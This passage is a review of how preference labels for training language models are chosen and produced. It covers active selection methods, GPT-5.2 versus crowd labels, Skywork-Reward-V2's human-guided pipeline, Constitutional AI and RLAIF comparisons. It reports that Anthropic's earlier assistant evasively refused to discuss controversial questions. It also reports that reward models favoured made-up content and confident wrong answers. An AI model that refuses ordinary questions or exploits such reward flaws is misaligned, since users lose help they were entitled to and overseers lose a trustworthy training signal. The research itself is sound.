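Melikidze and colleagues introduced two selection methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either method outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the labels is enough. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on a full dataset without active selection.

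Both studies used labels from models rather than people. Oh and colleagues used reward models and GPT-5 models, and Melikidze and colleagues used an LLM judge that graded each response on four qualities. Both tested which pairs are useful for training when a machine applies a fairly stable standard. They can't show whether selection would work as well with people who disagree or get tired.

Their results also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, selecting pairs for uncertainty or for two strong responses also improved the language model less than choosing pairs at random. The successful methods selected pairs with wide gaps in quality, which were easy to find because 30 different models had written the responses. Oh and colleagues also preferred wide gaps, but they had to find them among responses from a single model, and they measured the gaps with the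 model they were training. Its responses were probably more alike, and its estimates of their quality less reliable. No experiment has isolated these differences, so this explanation is tentative.

DeltaQwen complicates the case for buying labels at all. It needs no labels because it always treats the larger Qwen model's response as the better one, yet it gave the best average result with DPO. It did much worse than random pairs at training a reward model, and it lost much of its advantage with other training methods. Still, the DPO result shows that a pair can be useful for training even when no one needs to label it.

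The "best pairs" can mean those that teach the model the most or those for which a human label adds the most information. When one response wins with 95% probability, the label carries about 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an even pair. Asking a person to label that pair would mostly waste their time, although the model may learn a great deal from the contrast. A developer could therefore train on machine labels for pairs with a clear winner and ask people only about the doubtful ones.

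### Which doubts can an answer settle?

Suppose one response has an estimated lead of 3 points in a reward model's score, give or take 2. The uncertainty is large, but the true lead is between 1 and 5, so the winner is already clear. Another response leads by 0.2, give or take 0.5. That estimate is much more precise, but either response could still be better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the next question should be about the second pair. Their rule is to ask about the pair with the most remaining uncertainty:

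remaining uncertainty = width of the error margin − size of the estimated lead

For the pair with the large lead, this is 2 − 3 = −1, so no question is needed. For the close pair, it is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

In theory, this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Zhao and Jun consider d unrelated comparisons, where one has a small score gap ε and the rest have clear winners. A method that reduces uncertainty equally everywhere needs a number of labels that grows like d/ε², while theirs needs a number that grows like d + 1/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 comparisons and a gap of 0.1, these expressions give 10,000 and 200. Zhao and Jun also report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets.

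Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also prioritise closely matched pairs. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, is based on chess tournaments that pair players with similar scores. In each round it favours the pairs with the highest value of p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that one item wins. This value is 0.25 when both items are equally likely to win and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance.

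In a simulation with 100 items, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better, so Swiss InfoGain used about 86% fewer. The program generated the answers from true values it had assigned to the items, so no person judged anything. One hundred items form only 4,950 different pairs, so the random method compared each pair about 3.5 times on average. Large preference datasets hold thousands of prompts and rarely repeat a comparison so often, so the 86% reduction probably doesn't carry over to them.

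Both methods assume that each item or pair has one true answer that more labels will reveal. When annotators are evenly split over reply length, no such answer exists. Zhao and Jun's theory excludes exact ties, and the number of labels it requires grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. A method that targets close contests could therefore use much of its labeling budget on matters of taste.

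*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tries to distinguish ignorance from a true near-tie. Suppose two reward models give a response a 10% chance of winning and two others give it 90%. The average is 50%, but each model is confident, so another label could help resolve their disagreement. If all four give 50%, they agree that the pair is close, and another label won't help much. AERO discards a pair when the models' individual predictions are too close to even, roughly between 29% and 71%. It measures disagreement separately, by having each reward model pick the best of 20 responses to a prompt. Prompts with widely split picks go to an outside judge, and the reward models label pairs for the rest. The reward models never train on their own labels, because that could reinforce their mistakes.

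AERO achieved higher win rates than three other methods on two small models when each method used the same number of outside labels, up to 30,000. Its lead over the strongest of them was small on one model and clearer on the other. The outside labels again came from a reward model. If people did the labeling, discarding near-ties would reduce the number of labels needed, but it could also remove the pairs that show where groups of people want different things. Finding those differences would require choosing which people to ask as well as which pairs to show them.

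### Selected human labels against thousands of cheap ones

The study with real human labels is about classification, not preference pairs. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. An LLM selected 25,974 comments about immigration from about 278,000 on political parties' accounts. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these, judging whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

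The researchers used comments that several people had labelled for development and testing. The other 3,800 had one human label each and were available for training. To simulate active learning, the researchers revealed a comment's label when a selection method chose that comment. Each run began with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds. Separately, GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions about the whole pool of comments. These results are for ModernGBERT, one of the four models the researchers trained. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments.

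| Training labels | Number | Labelling cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, chosen at random | 530 | $44 | 0.677 |
| Human, chosen by uncertainty | 530 | $44 | 0.703 |
| Human, all available | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.2, same number | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.2, whole pool | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 |

The large set of GPT-5.2 labels cost less than the 530 selected human labels and gave a better classifier. It also gave a better classifier with two of the other three models, by about 0.05. With the fourth, german-bert, the two sets gave nearly equal scores (0.718 and 0.714), and all 3,800 human labels gave the highest score, 0.740.

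None of the four selection methods reliably beat random sampling. Choosing the comments on which the classifier was most uncertain came closest. With human labels, it ended slightly ahead of random sampling on all four models, by 0.002 to 0.026. This looks like a real benefit, but a much smaller one than switching to GPT-5.2 gave on the models where that helped. Hakimi and colleagues point out that the LLM had already removed irrelevant comments, which left less room for selection to improve the results.

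The human labels also had a disadvantage that selection can't fix, because only one crowd worker labeled each training comment, while the test used the majority opinion of several. The workers agreed only moderately, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.47. Several labels per comment would presumably have been more accurate, but would have cost several times as much.

People were still essential because they supplied the standard for testing, and writing a good question for them also produced a better prompt for GPT-5.2. In a pilot study, annotators who made one overall judgement per comment had low agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175), so the researchers split the judgement into two questions. This also improved GPT-5.2's labels. With 3,800 labels, classifiers trained on answers to the two questions scored 0.018 to 0.050 higher than those trained on a single overall judgement.

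### When selection is worth the trouble

Whether selection is worthwhile depends first on the price of a label. A crowd worker's label in the TikTok study cost about 8 cents, so a selection method that saved 5,000 labels would save about $415, and the extra computing and engineering could easily cost more. If a label needs $20 of a doctor's time, the same method would save $100,000. Selection also makes annotators wait, because each round of questions depends on the answers to the previous round. Xu and colleagues found no clear benefit from dividing the work into very small batches and recommend about two large ones.

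Selection, like labelling rules, helps more when the useful examples are rare. Suppose 1% of the messages to an online furniture shop report an injury from a collapsing chair. A random sample of 500 messages will contain about five of these reports. If a selection method finds 50, the model could learn much more about how to answer them from the same amount of human work. If someone has already filtered the messages so that half report injuries, a random sample will do nearly as well as selection.

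But targeted feedback works only if the model is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. All the LLM labellers also marked comments about border control as hostile far more often than people did. A team that sent only low-confidence comments to people would miss many of these errors. Having people also label a random sample of comments would reveal them, because the sample would include comments the classifier is sure about.

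## Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels that guide machine labelling

An LLM may label preference pairs more accurately if it first sees how people labelled similar ones. Skywork AI, a company that publishes open reward models, used this idea to check a very large dataset with fairly few human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, called SynPref-40M, of which the team kept 26 million to train eight reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. A version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

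The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of them contained text written by a language model. Each pair already had a label, but many labels were unreliable. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9% on seven benchmarks, slightly less than the 69.4% from the best single dataset. The researchers therefore looked for wrong labels instead of more pairs. In stage one, people and LLMs reviewed about a million pairs over eight rounds. Stage two processed the rest without people.

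### Gold labels

Before anyone judged a pair, an LLM described it. The description gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a good response, and a guideline for judging that pair. People checked 500 descriptions and accepted 96% of the task types and 87% of the objectivity labels. They rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

Annotators then chose the better response by following the guideline, which they could correct. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an LLM run any code. They could also ask LLMs for advice but weren't allowed to let one decide. If they couldn't tell which response was better, they discarded the pair.

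The researchers call these labels "gold" and count them as human because a person made the final decision. But an LLM usually wrote the standard, and for many objective pairs LLMs also judged each response in advance to save the annotator time. An annotator who sees an LLM's verdict first may simply accept it. HelpSteer3's rules, by contrast, banned language models altogether.

### From gold labels to silver ones

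LLMs supply the "silver" labels, which the reward model trains on. The researchers then test the reward model on the gold pairs. For each gold pair, they use the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate p, the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. The value of p determines k, the number of similar pairs to retrieve from the unchecked pool:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

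| Reward model's p | Calculation | Similar pairs retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (wrong) | Maximum | 8 |
| 0.55 (barely right) | 8 × 0.45 = 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.73 (right) | 8 × 0.27 = 2.2 | 3 |
| 0.95 (confidently right) | 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 | 1 |

The search therefore retrieves at least twice as many pairs after a wrong prediction as after a right one. It measures similarity using the conversation and its description, not the two responses. If the reward model wrongly preferred a long apology as the reply to the furniture shop's customer, the search would retrieve other complaints that call for the same qualities in a reply.

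LLMs label the retrieved pairs. For each pair, a second search finds similar gold pairs, and up to eight of them go into the prompt with their human labels. Several LLMs each label the pair more than once, and the program combines the answers, first within each model and then across models. It also shuffles the order of the two responses, since LLM judges can favour a response because of its position. The new silver labels go into the training data for the next round, while people add more gold labels.

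RLTHF used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which labels people should correct. Skywork-Reward-V2 uses the reward model's errors mainly to choose what the LLMs label next, and uses the human labels as examples and tests.

### Stage two: filtering without people

Even LLM labelling was too expensive for all of the remaining 39 million or so pairs, so the researchers first compared each existing label with the prediction of the best reward model from stage one. They kept the label if the model gave the labelled winner any probability above 0.5. Otherwise, LLMs labelled the pair, again with gold examples in the prompt.

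A second filter used another reward model, trained only on the gold labels. It kept a label if it matched the output of this gold model and that of either the LLMs or the best stage-one model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without any new LLM labelling.

The process discarded about 14 million pairs. The researchers reversed the labels of these pairs and added them to the training data for an experimental model, which raised its benchmark average from 85.8% to 88.6% and suggests that many of the original labels were backwards.

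People also checked random samples of the filter's decisions. They agreed with the filter on 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed, compared with 71% and 60% when two of Skywork's older reward models did the filtering. If the 86% held for all 26 million pairs, people would still dispute about 3.6 million labels.

### How much human work it took

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project, including some of the researchers, who did it unpaid. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Liu and colleagues don't give an exact number, only that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification.

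Skywork-Reward-V2 doesn't give the total hours either. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, so 100,000 labels could have taken from 280 to 8,300 hours. At the reported price of $0.10 to $0.70 each, those labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000. Labelling all 40 million pairs at the same prices would cost $4 million to $28 million.

The paper doesn't report what the LLM labelling and computing cost, so the actual saving can't be calculated. Its budgeting advice includes a worked example that assumes $0.50 for a gold label, $0.05 for a silver one and $0.01 for each pair in stage two. At those prices, 100,000 gold labels would cost $50,000, 900,000 silver labels $45,000, and stage two about $390,000. The total would be about one-fortieth of the cost of labelling everything by hand. Human labels would make up 0.25% of all labels and about a tenth of the total cost.

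### What the human labels added

To find out which parts of the process mattered, the researchers ran two sets of tests on the first round of stage one. In the first set, they added new pairs to the initial training data and varied who checked the labels. Checking by LLMs alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points over the initial model, which could easily be chance. Adding retrieved gold examples to the LLMs' prompt raised it by another 0.9 points. Human checking gave the largest gain, 2.3 points over the initial model.

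The second set of tests varied how people made their judgements. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs, each under different conditions.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The LLM's description and guideline as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and LLM tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

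Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from human judgement alone may be noise. The gain of 3.2 is much too large to be explained that way. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowd workers missed factual errors when a response sounded confident. An annotator who has to look up the claim is less likely to miss such an error.

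People who saw only the two responses helped the reward model about as little as LLMs working alone did in the first set of tests, which suggests that human labels are not always better than a machine's. How someone makes a judgement can matter more than whether a person made it, and perhaps more than how many judgements there are, though no test compared careful labels with a larger number of quick ones at the same cost. Looking things up takes time, so the full protocol probably used more human work per label as well as better tools.

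The test also cannot separate the effects of those tools, because annotators with the full protocol had search, LLM advice and stricter rules all at once. On a difficult maths problem, the improvement may have come mostly from the LLM, since Liu and colleagues found LLMs more reliable than their annotators on maths and programming.

A separate comparison measured how often different methods reproduced the gold labels:

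| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLMs with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The table is evidence that the retrieved examples teach LLMs to follow the annotators' protocol, not that the last method understands people's preferences better than people do. Annotators made the gold labels with LLM help, which favors methods that also use LLMs, and the retrieved examples came from the same gold set.

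Both sets of tests cover only one round, but another experiment followed an early version of the process through all eight. Without any checking, the average score rose from 70.0 to 72.2 as the researchers added pairs. When LLMs and the reward model did the checking, it reached 74.2 without human guidance and 79.0 with it. Reversing the rejected labels as well raised these scores to 74.5 and 83.0.

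The paper reports that human guidance adds eight to nine points, which is correct for the versions with reversed labels, but the benefit is 4.8 points without the reversals. The version with human guidance also trained on the gold labels, so part of its lead may come from that training rather than from the labels' use as examples. Still, the lead grew over the rounds, so the first-round results were unlikely to be due to chance.

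### Do the reward models agree with people?

The best model trained on the 26 million pairs, based on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 85.8% on the seven benchmarks. The previous best open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. Several of these benchmarks either test whether a reward model can identify a correct answer or use labels that models helped to make, so the average only partly measures human preference.

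One benchmark, PPE Preference, does use human choices. It has about 16,000 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models. The Skywork model matched 77.3% of these choices, while the older 70-billion-parameter model matched 64.2%. The labels can't explain all of this gap, because a model based on Qwen3-8B and trained on the same 26 million pairs matched only 70.6%.

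Liu and colleagues also ran a human evaluation on an internal set of pairs. Their best model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They don't say how many people or pairs were involved. If the judges followed the gold protocol, the test would favour a model trained to reproduce that protocol's labels.

Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Qwen3-8B version with a reward model that Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the response that people preferred.

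| Type of question | Pairs | Skywork, Qwen3-8B | Arena's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 195 | 57.3 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8 | 87.5 |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 65.5 | 71.5 |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 59.6 | 74.2 |

Arena's model learned from millions of human labels and Skywork's from a hundred thousand or so, but that may not fully explain the result, because Arena's model is also four times as large and its comparisons came from the company's own site. Some of Li's team work at Arena, and the test left out Skywork's best model. Even so, 59.6% on everyday questions is weak for a model with such high benchmark scores, since guessing would give 50%.

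Skywork's best model did badly in a narrower test. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes 291 human comparisons between a response that used stored memories about the user and one that didn't. The model's choices matched people's in 52.9% of them, less than the 55.0% it would have got by always choosing the response without memories. It chose the response with memories 81.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% for people. The model wasn't trained for this task, so the result mostly shows that a general reward model can fail on a kind of preference its training data didn't cover.

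*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for specific biases, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. All five preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the researchers made a correct solution to a maths problem longer, several of the newer models became more likely to prefer a shorter, incorrect one. Fein and colleagues think that attempts to remove the familiar preference for long responses had gone too far.

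In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had an LLM propose and refine possible biases. They found that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model often wrongly favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. The preference for made-up content is surprising because Skywork's annotators had to check facts with a search engine. One possible reason is that stage two kept most labels because they matched the preferences of a reward model, which can't look anything up.

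### How errors in the gold set spread

A wrong gold label can do more damage than a wrong label in an ordinary dataset. Suppose an annotator marks the worse of two replies as better, and the reward model correctly scores the other one higher. The program counts this as the reward model's error and retrieves the maximum of eight similar pairs. The wrong label may then appear as an example in the prompts for those pairs, and the gold reward model is also trained on it.

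Isolated mistakes probably do little harm, because the other examples in the prompt will usually be right. Mistakes that annotators share are more serious. If the guidelines give too little weight to honest uncertainty, for instance, most of the examples will too, and both of the reward models used as filters in stage two will make the same mistake.

The protocol also leaves out some preferences that people disagree about. Annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and followed a guideline for each pair instead of their own taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. In early experiments, reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to learn superficial features such as formatting, which gave them a practical reason to avoid conflicting labels.

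## Constitutional AI: people write principles and a model labels

Skywork's annotators judged tens of thousands of pairs so that LLMs could imitate them on many more. In Constitutional AI, people write principles for judging which response is less harmful, and a language model applies them. People give almost no examples of this judgement themselves. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Constitutional AI*. They call the set of principles a constitution, partly to make the point that every AI system follows some principles, even if they are unwritten.

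Anthropic wanted Constitutional AI to correct a fault in its earlier assistant, which had learned from human comparisons of responses. Crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable message, it sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation.

### One prompt through both phases

The method starts from a "helpful-only" model, which the researchers had trained with RLHF on human judgements of helpfulness alone. It tends to do what users ask, even when the request is harmful. Suppose a user writes that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks what to put in its food to keep it quiet. The supervised phase goes like this:

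1. The helpful-only model answers. It recommends a sedative and suggests hiding it in a sausage.
2. The program picks one of 16 principles at random and instructs the model to criticise its answer accordingly, for instance by identifying anything dangerous or illegal. The model replies that drugging someone else's dog could kill it and is probably a crime.
3. The program instructs the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advises against drugging the dog and suggests talking to the neighbour or reporting the noise.
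4. The second and third steps repeat, each time with a newly drawn principle, until there are four revisions.
5. A model that has had no such training yet learns by SFT to give the revised answers to the original prompt. The training examples leave out the principles and the criticism.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. With large models, skipping the criticism made little difference. Bai and colleagues kept it because it may reveal some of the model's reasoning.

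In the reinforcement-learning phase, the newly trained model writes two answers to the question about the dog. Answer A is only a refusal. Answer B explains the danger and describes how to make a noise complaint. A feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and a principle from a second set of 16. One such principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The program reads the probabilities the feedback model assigns to each answer, say 20% for A and 80% for B, and uses them as the label. A reward model trains on many such labels, and the rest of the process works as in RLHF.

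Using probabilities instead of a plain "B is better" limits how strongly one label can pull. If the label gives B a probability of q, the Bradley-Terry formula fits it best when

r(B) − r(A) = log( q / (1 − q) )

A label of 80% therefore sets a target gap of 1.39 points, and a label of 99% sets one of 4.60. In one version, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 100%. Assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap to at most 0.41 points.

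### The labels that still came from people

Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harmlessness, but people contributed a good deal of the other data:

| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Principles | 16 for revisions and 16 for comparisons | None |

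People made about 43% of the comparisons that trained the reward model. They also wrote the worked examples in the prompts, and human labels had trained the helpful-only model that produced the first answers and revisions. So the method stopped using people to label harm but left the labelling of helpfulness mostly unchanged.

### A new guideline against old labels

Crowd workers tested the results in conversations, choosing between two models' responses at each step. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained with a constitution were less harmful than the one trained on human labels for both qualities, and they were almost never evasive.

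But the test put the human-trained assistant at a disadvantage. The researchers told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The workers who had labelled the assistant's training data had no such instruction, and their labels probably favoured evasion. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the new instruction probably lowered the assistant's scores. The comparison therefore varied both the guideline and who applied it, and human labels made under the new guideline might have closed some of the gap.

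The result is better evidence of a practical advantage: developers can change the guideline and relabel everything without hiring anyone. With too much training, Bai and colleagues' assistants became harsh towards users or added stock phrases of comfort, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. The answers seemed to improve, although the researchers judged this only by reading them.

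### Equal numbers of human and AI labels

A fairer comparison would use the same pairs and change only who labels them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the general name for RLHF with a model's labels in place of people's. The researchers took pairs that people had already labelled, including the Reddit summaries in TL;DR and Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large language model label them too. They then trained one small model on the human labels and another on the AI labels.

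Human raters ranked the results without knowing the training labels' source:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI-trained model preferred to SFT model | 71% | 63% |
| Human-trained model preferred to SFT model | 73% | 64% |
| AI-trained model preferred to human-trained model | 50% | 52% |

On a third task, writing harmless replies, the raters judged each response separately. They rated 88% of the AI-trained model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained model and 64% for the SFT model.

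In the first two tasks, the differences between AI and human labels were not statistically significant. Part of the improvement over the SFT model came from length, because both kinds of training made the summaries longer. Correcting for length lowered the 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, so the AI-trained and human-trained models still did about equally well.

Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label for a pair of summaries costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Labelling the roughly 92,000 pairs in the dataset would therefore cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. The estimate uses GPT-4's prices at the time and Google's published rates for annotation, and it leaves out the cost of training annotators or setting up the labelling model. It also compares the cost of equal numbers of labels, not the results of equal spending.

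The AI labels matched the human ones only moderately well. With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78% of the summary pairs, 69% of the helpfulness pairs and 72% of the harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on pairs where the annotator had been very confident, which are presumably easier, so it is not directly comparable with the 73% to 77% at which people agreed with one another on that dataset.

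Reward models trained on AI labels were also worse at predicting people's choices in all three tasks. For helpful replies, they were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for those trained on human labels. Yet people liked the final models equally. In another experiment, the labelling prompt that produced the better summaries also produced the less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%). Agreement with annotators is the usual proxy for fidelity, but here it poorly predicted whether people would like the finished model. One possible reason is that a reward model trained on human labels also learns the habits of its particular annotators, which helps it predict their other choices but doesn't necessarily help it train a model that other people prefer.

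Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A model trained on both won 71% of its comparisons with the SFT model, and one trained on human labels alone won 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Although AI labels did well, Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law, because a labelling model may pass on its biases.

### Is the labeller simply a stronger model?

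AI feedback may seem to work because the labeller is much stronger than the model being trained. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open models first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step improved them, often by more than 10 points of win rate, but the researchers wondered whether GPT-4 could have taught the same thing more simply by writing the answers.

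They used the same prompts for every method. To test AI feedback, they trained models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better with every model they tried. When the feedback method also started from GPT-4's answers, the preferences added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave similar results. GPT-4 or Claude also judged the final models by the same criteria it had used for its preferences, which should have favoured the models trained on those preferences.

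Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the quality of the labels. A labeler can only choose among the answers collected. Suppose a strong model's answers are typically better than 80% of all possible answers, and a weak model's are better than 40%. Even a labeler that compares the weak model's answers perfectly will rarely find one as good as the strong model's typical answer. In a simulation of this case, imitating the strong model worked better than training on comparisons of the weak model's answers.

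The criticism has limits, which the paper mostly acknowledges. It doesn't extend to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one. For a language model, comparing can take more compute than writing, since it has to read both answers first. The experiments measured how well models followed general instructions, not whether a written principle could make them less harmful.

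Lee and colleagues' results show that the labeller doesn't always need to be stronger than the model in training. A labeller the same size as the model agreed with the human labels on only 62.7% of the summary pairs, but people still preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the SFT model 68% of the time. In another experiment, the labeller scored each reply from 1 to 10 during training. When the task was to write helpful replies, the labeller was an exact copy of the model before training, and people preferred the trained model 66% of the time.

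Later work uses weaker labellers or none. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a small model on some labelled pairs and has it label the rest, and argues that much more capable labellers don't necessarily give much better feedback. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses no labeller. It takes responses from two models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and always marks the larger model's response as better. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched the average score on 11 benchmarks of Tülu 3, an established recipe for training open models. Tülu 3 had GPT-4o score responses to 271,000 prompts, at a cost of about $10,000. DeltaQwen, in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also always marks the larger model's response as better.

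This seems to happen because a preference pair trains the model on the difference between two responses, so the better response need not be good. In a small experiment, Geng and colleagues started with a model that used about 6 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with 3 headings lowered the number to about 4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with 3 headings beat one with 2 raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

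This is a risk for anyone who writes principles. A principle such as "prefer the kinder answer" sets a direction but no limit, and the stock phrases of comfort from Anthropic's overtrained assistants look like a milder case of the same problem. Benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics also reward correct answers, which larger models are more likely to give anyway, but a model's larger size is no reason to think people would prefer its answer to a question about values.

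Comparisons stop helping when they are unreliable enough. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision using small models and people who had too little time. SFT still helped somewhat, but DPO on the comparisons added nothing. Using the comparisons to decide which human-written answers to replace with a model's, and then repeating SFT, worked better. Geng and colleagues' labels also contained mistakes but were right on average, which may be the important difference.

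### A few sentences behind many labels

Each of the 16 principles for comparisons determined about 11,400 labels. An InstructGPT contractor ranked responses to roughly 830 prompts on average, so a badly worded principle could affect far more labels than a contractor who misunderstood the guideline.

Suppose a user asks how many painkillers are dangerous. The user may be a worried parent or someone thinking of suicide. One possible answer gives the limit and an emergency phone number, and another gives only the phone number. A principle that says "choose the less harmful answer" doesn't settle which is better. Human annotators would probably split, and anyone who looked at their labels could see that the principle was unclear. A feedback model may resolve the ambiguity the same way nearly every time, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*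 (2025) accordingly describes AI feedback as low in noise but high in bias.

Drawing principles at random reduces the risk somewhat, because no single wording decides every label. Bai and colleagues found that using all 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one. However, many of the principles were similar, and the same researchers wrote them all. They say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and recommend that a wider group take over the task. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that principles specific enough to be useful also encode some of the designers' own preferences.

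Vaguer principles don't remove those preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) uses a principle as short as "best for humanity". The labelling model first answers the prompt, then criticises the other answers using its own as a reference, and then chooses between them. The paper reports good results with a 13-billion-parameter labeller. But three words can't contain much guidance about painkillers or barking dogs, so most of it must come from the labeller's earlier training, which nobody can inspect by reading the principle. According to *C3AI* (2025), earlier research found that a few general principles make an assistant fairly harmless, while specific ones give finer control over its behaviour.

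Still, people can read a constitution and argue about it. Bai and colleagues note that even when developers publish tens of thousands of human labels, nobody can grasp their combined effect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues that the public can understand and debate Constitutional AI's values more easily than the choices of crowd workers. This advantage applies to the text, not to how the model interprets it. *C3AI* observes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles in its constitution.

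### Principles from the public

If a few sentences govern so many labels, it matters a great deal who writes them. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on statements about how an AI system should behave, and let them add their own. The participants contributed more than 1,000 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them as principles, and trained a model on the resulting constitution. They compared it with a model trained the same way on principles written at Anthropic.

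The two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, so the public's principles may have improved fairness. But these tests can't measure whether the participants would recognise their wishes in the model's answers, which is closer to the project's aim.

Four of the researchers turned the public's statements into principles, and each time they merged two statements or changed a wording, they had to decide what participants had meant. The feedback model then interpreted those principles. Voting on general statements, unlike labeling examples, leaves no evidence of how people would decide particular cases. For example, two participants can both vote for "the AI should protect people from harm" but disagree about the painkiller case.

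*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic alignment but warns that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. If 70% of participants support a principle, it can govern every answer, including those given to the other 30%. Preference datasets that keep one label per pair have a similar problem, but a constitution at least lets the outvoted group see which principle it was outvoted on.

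### Longer constitutions and written specifications

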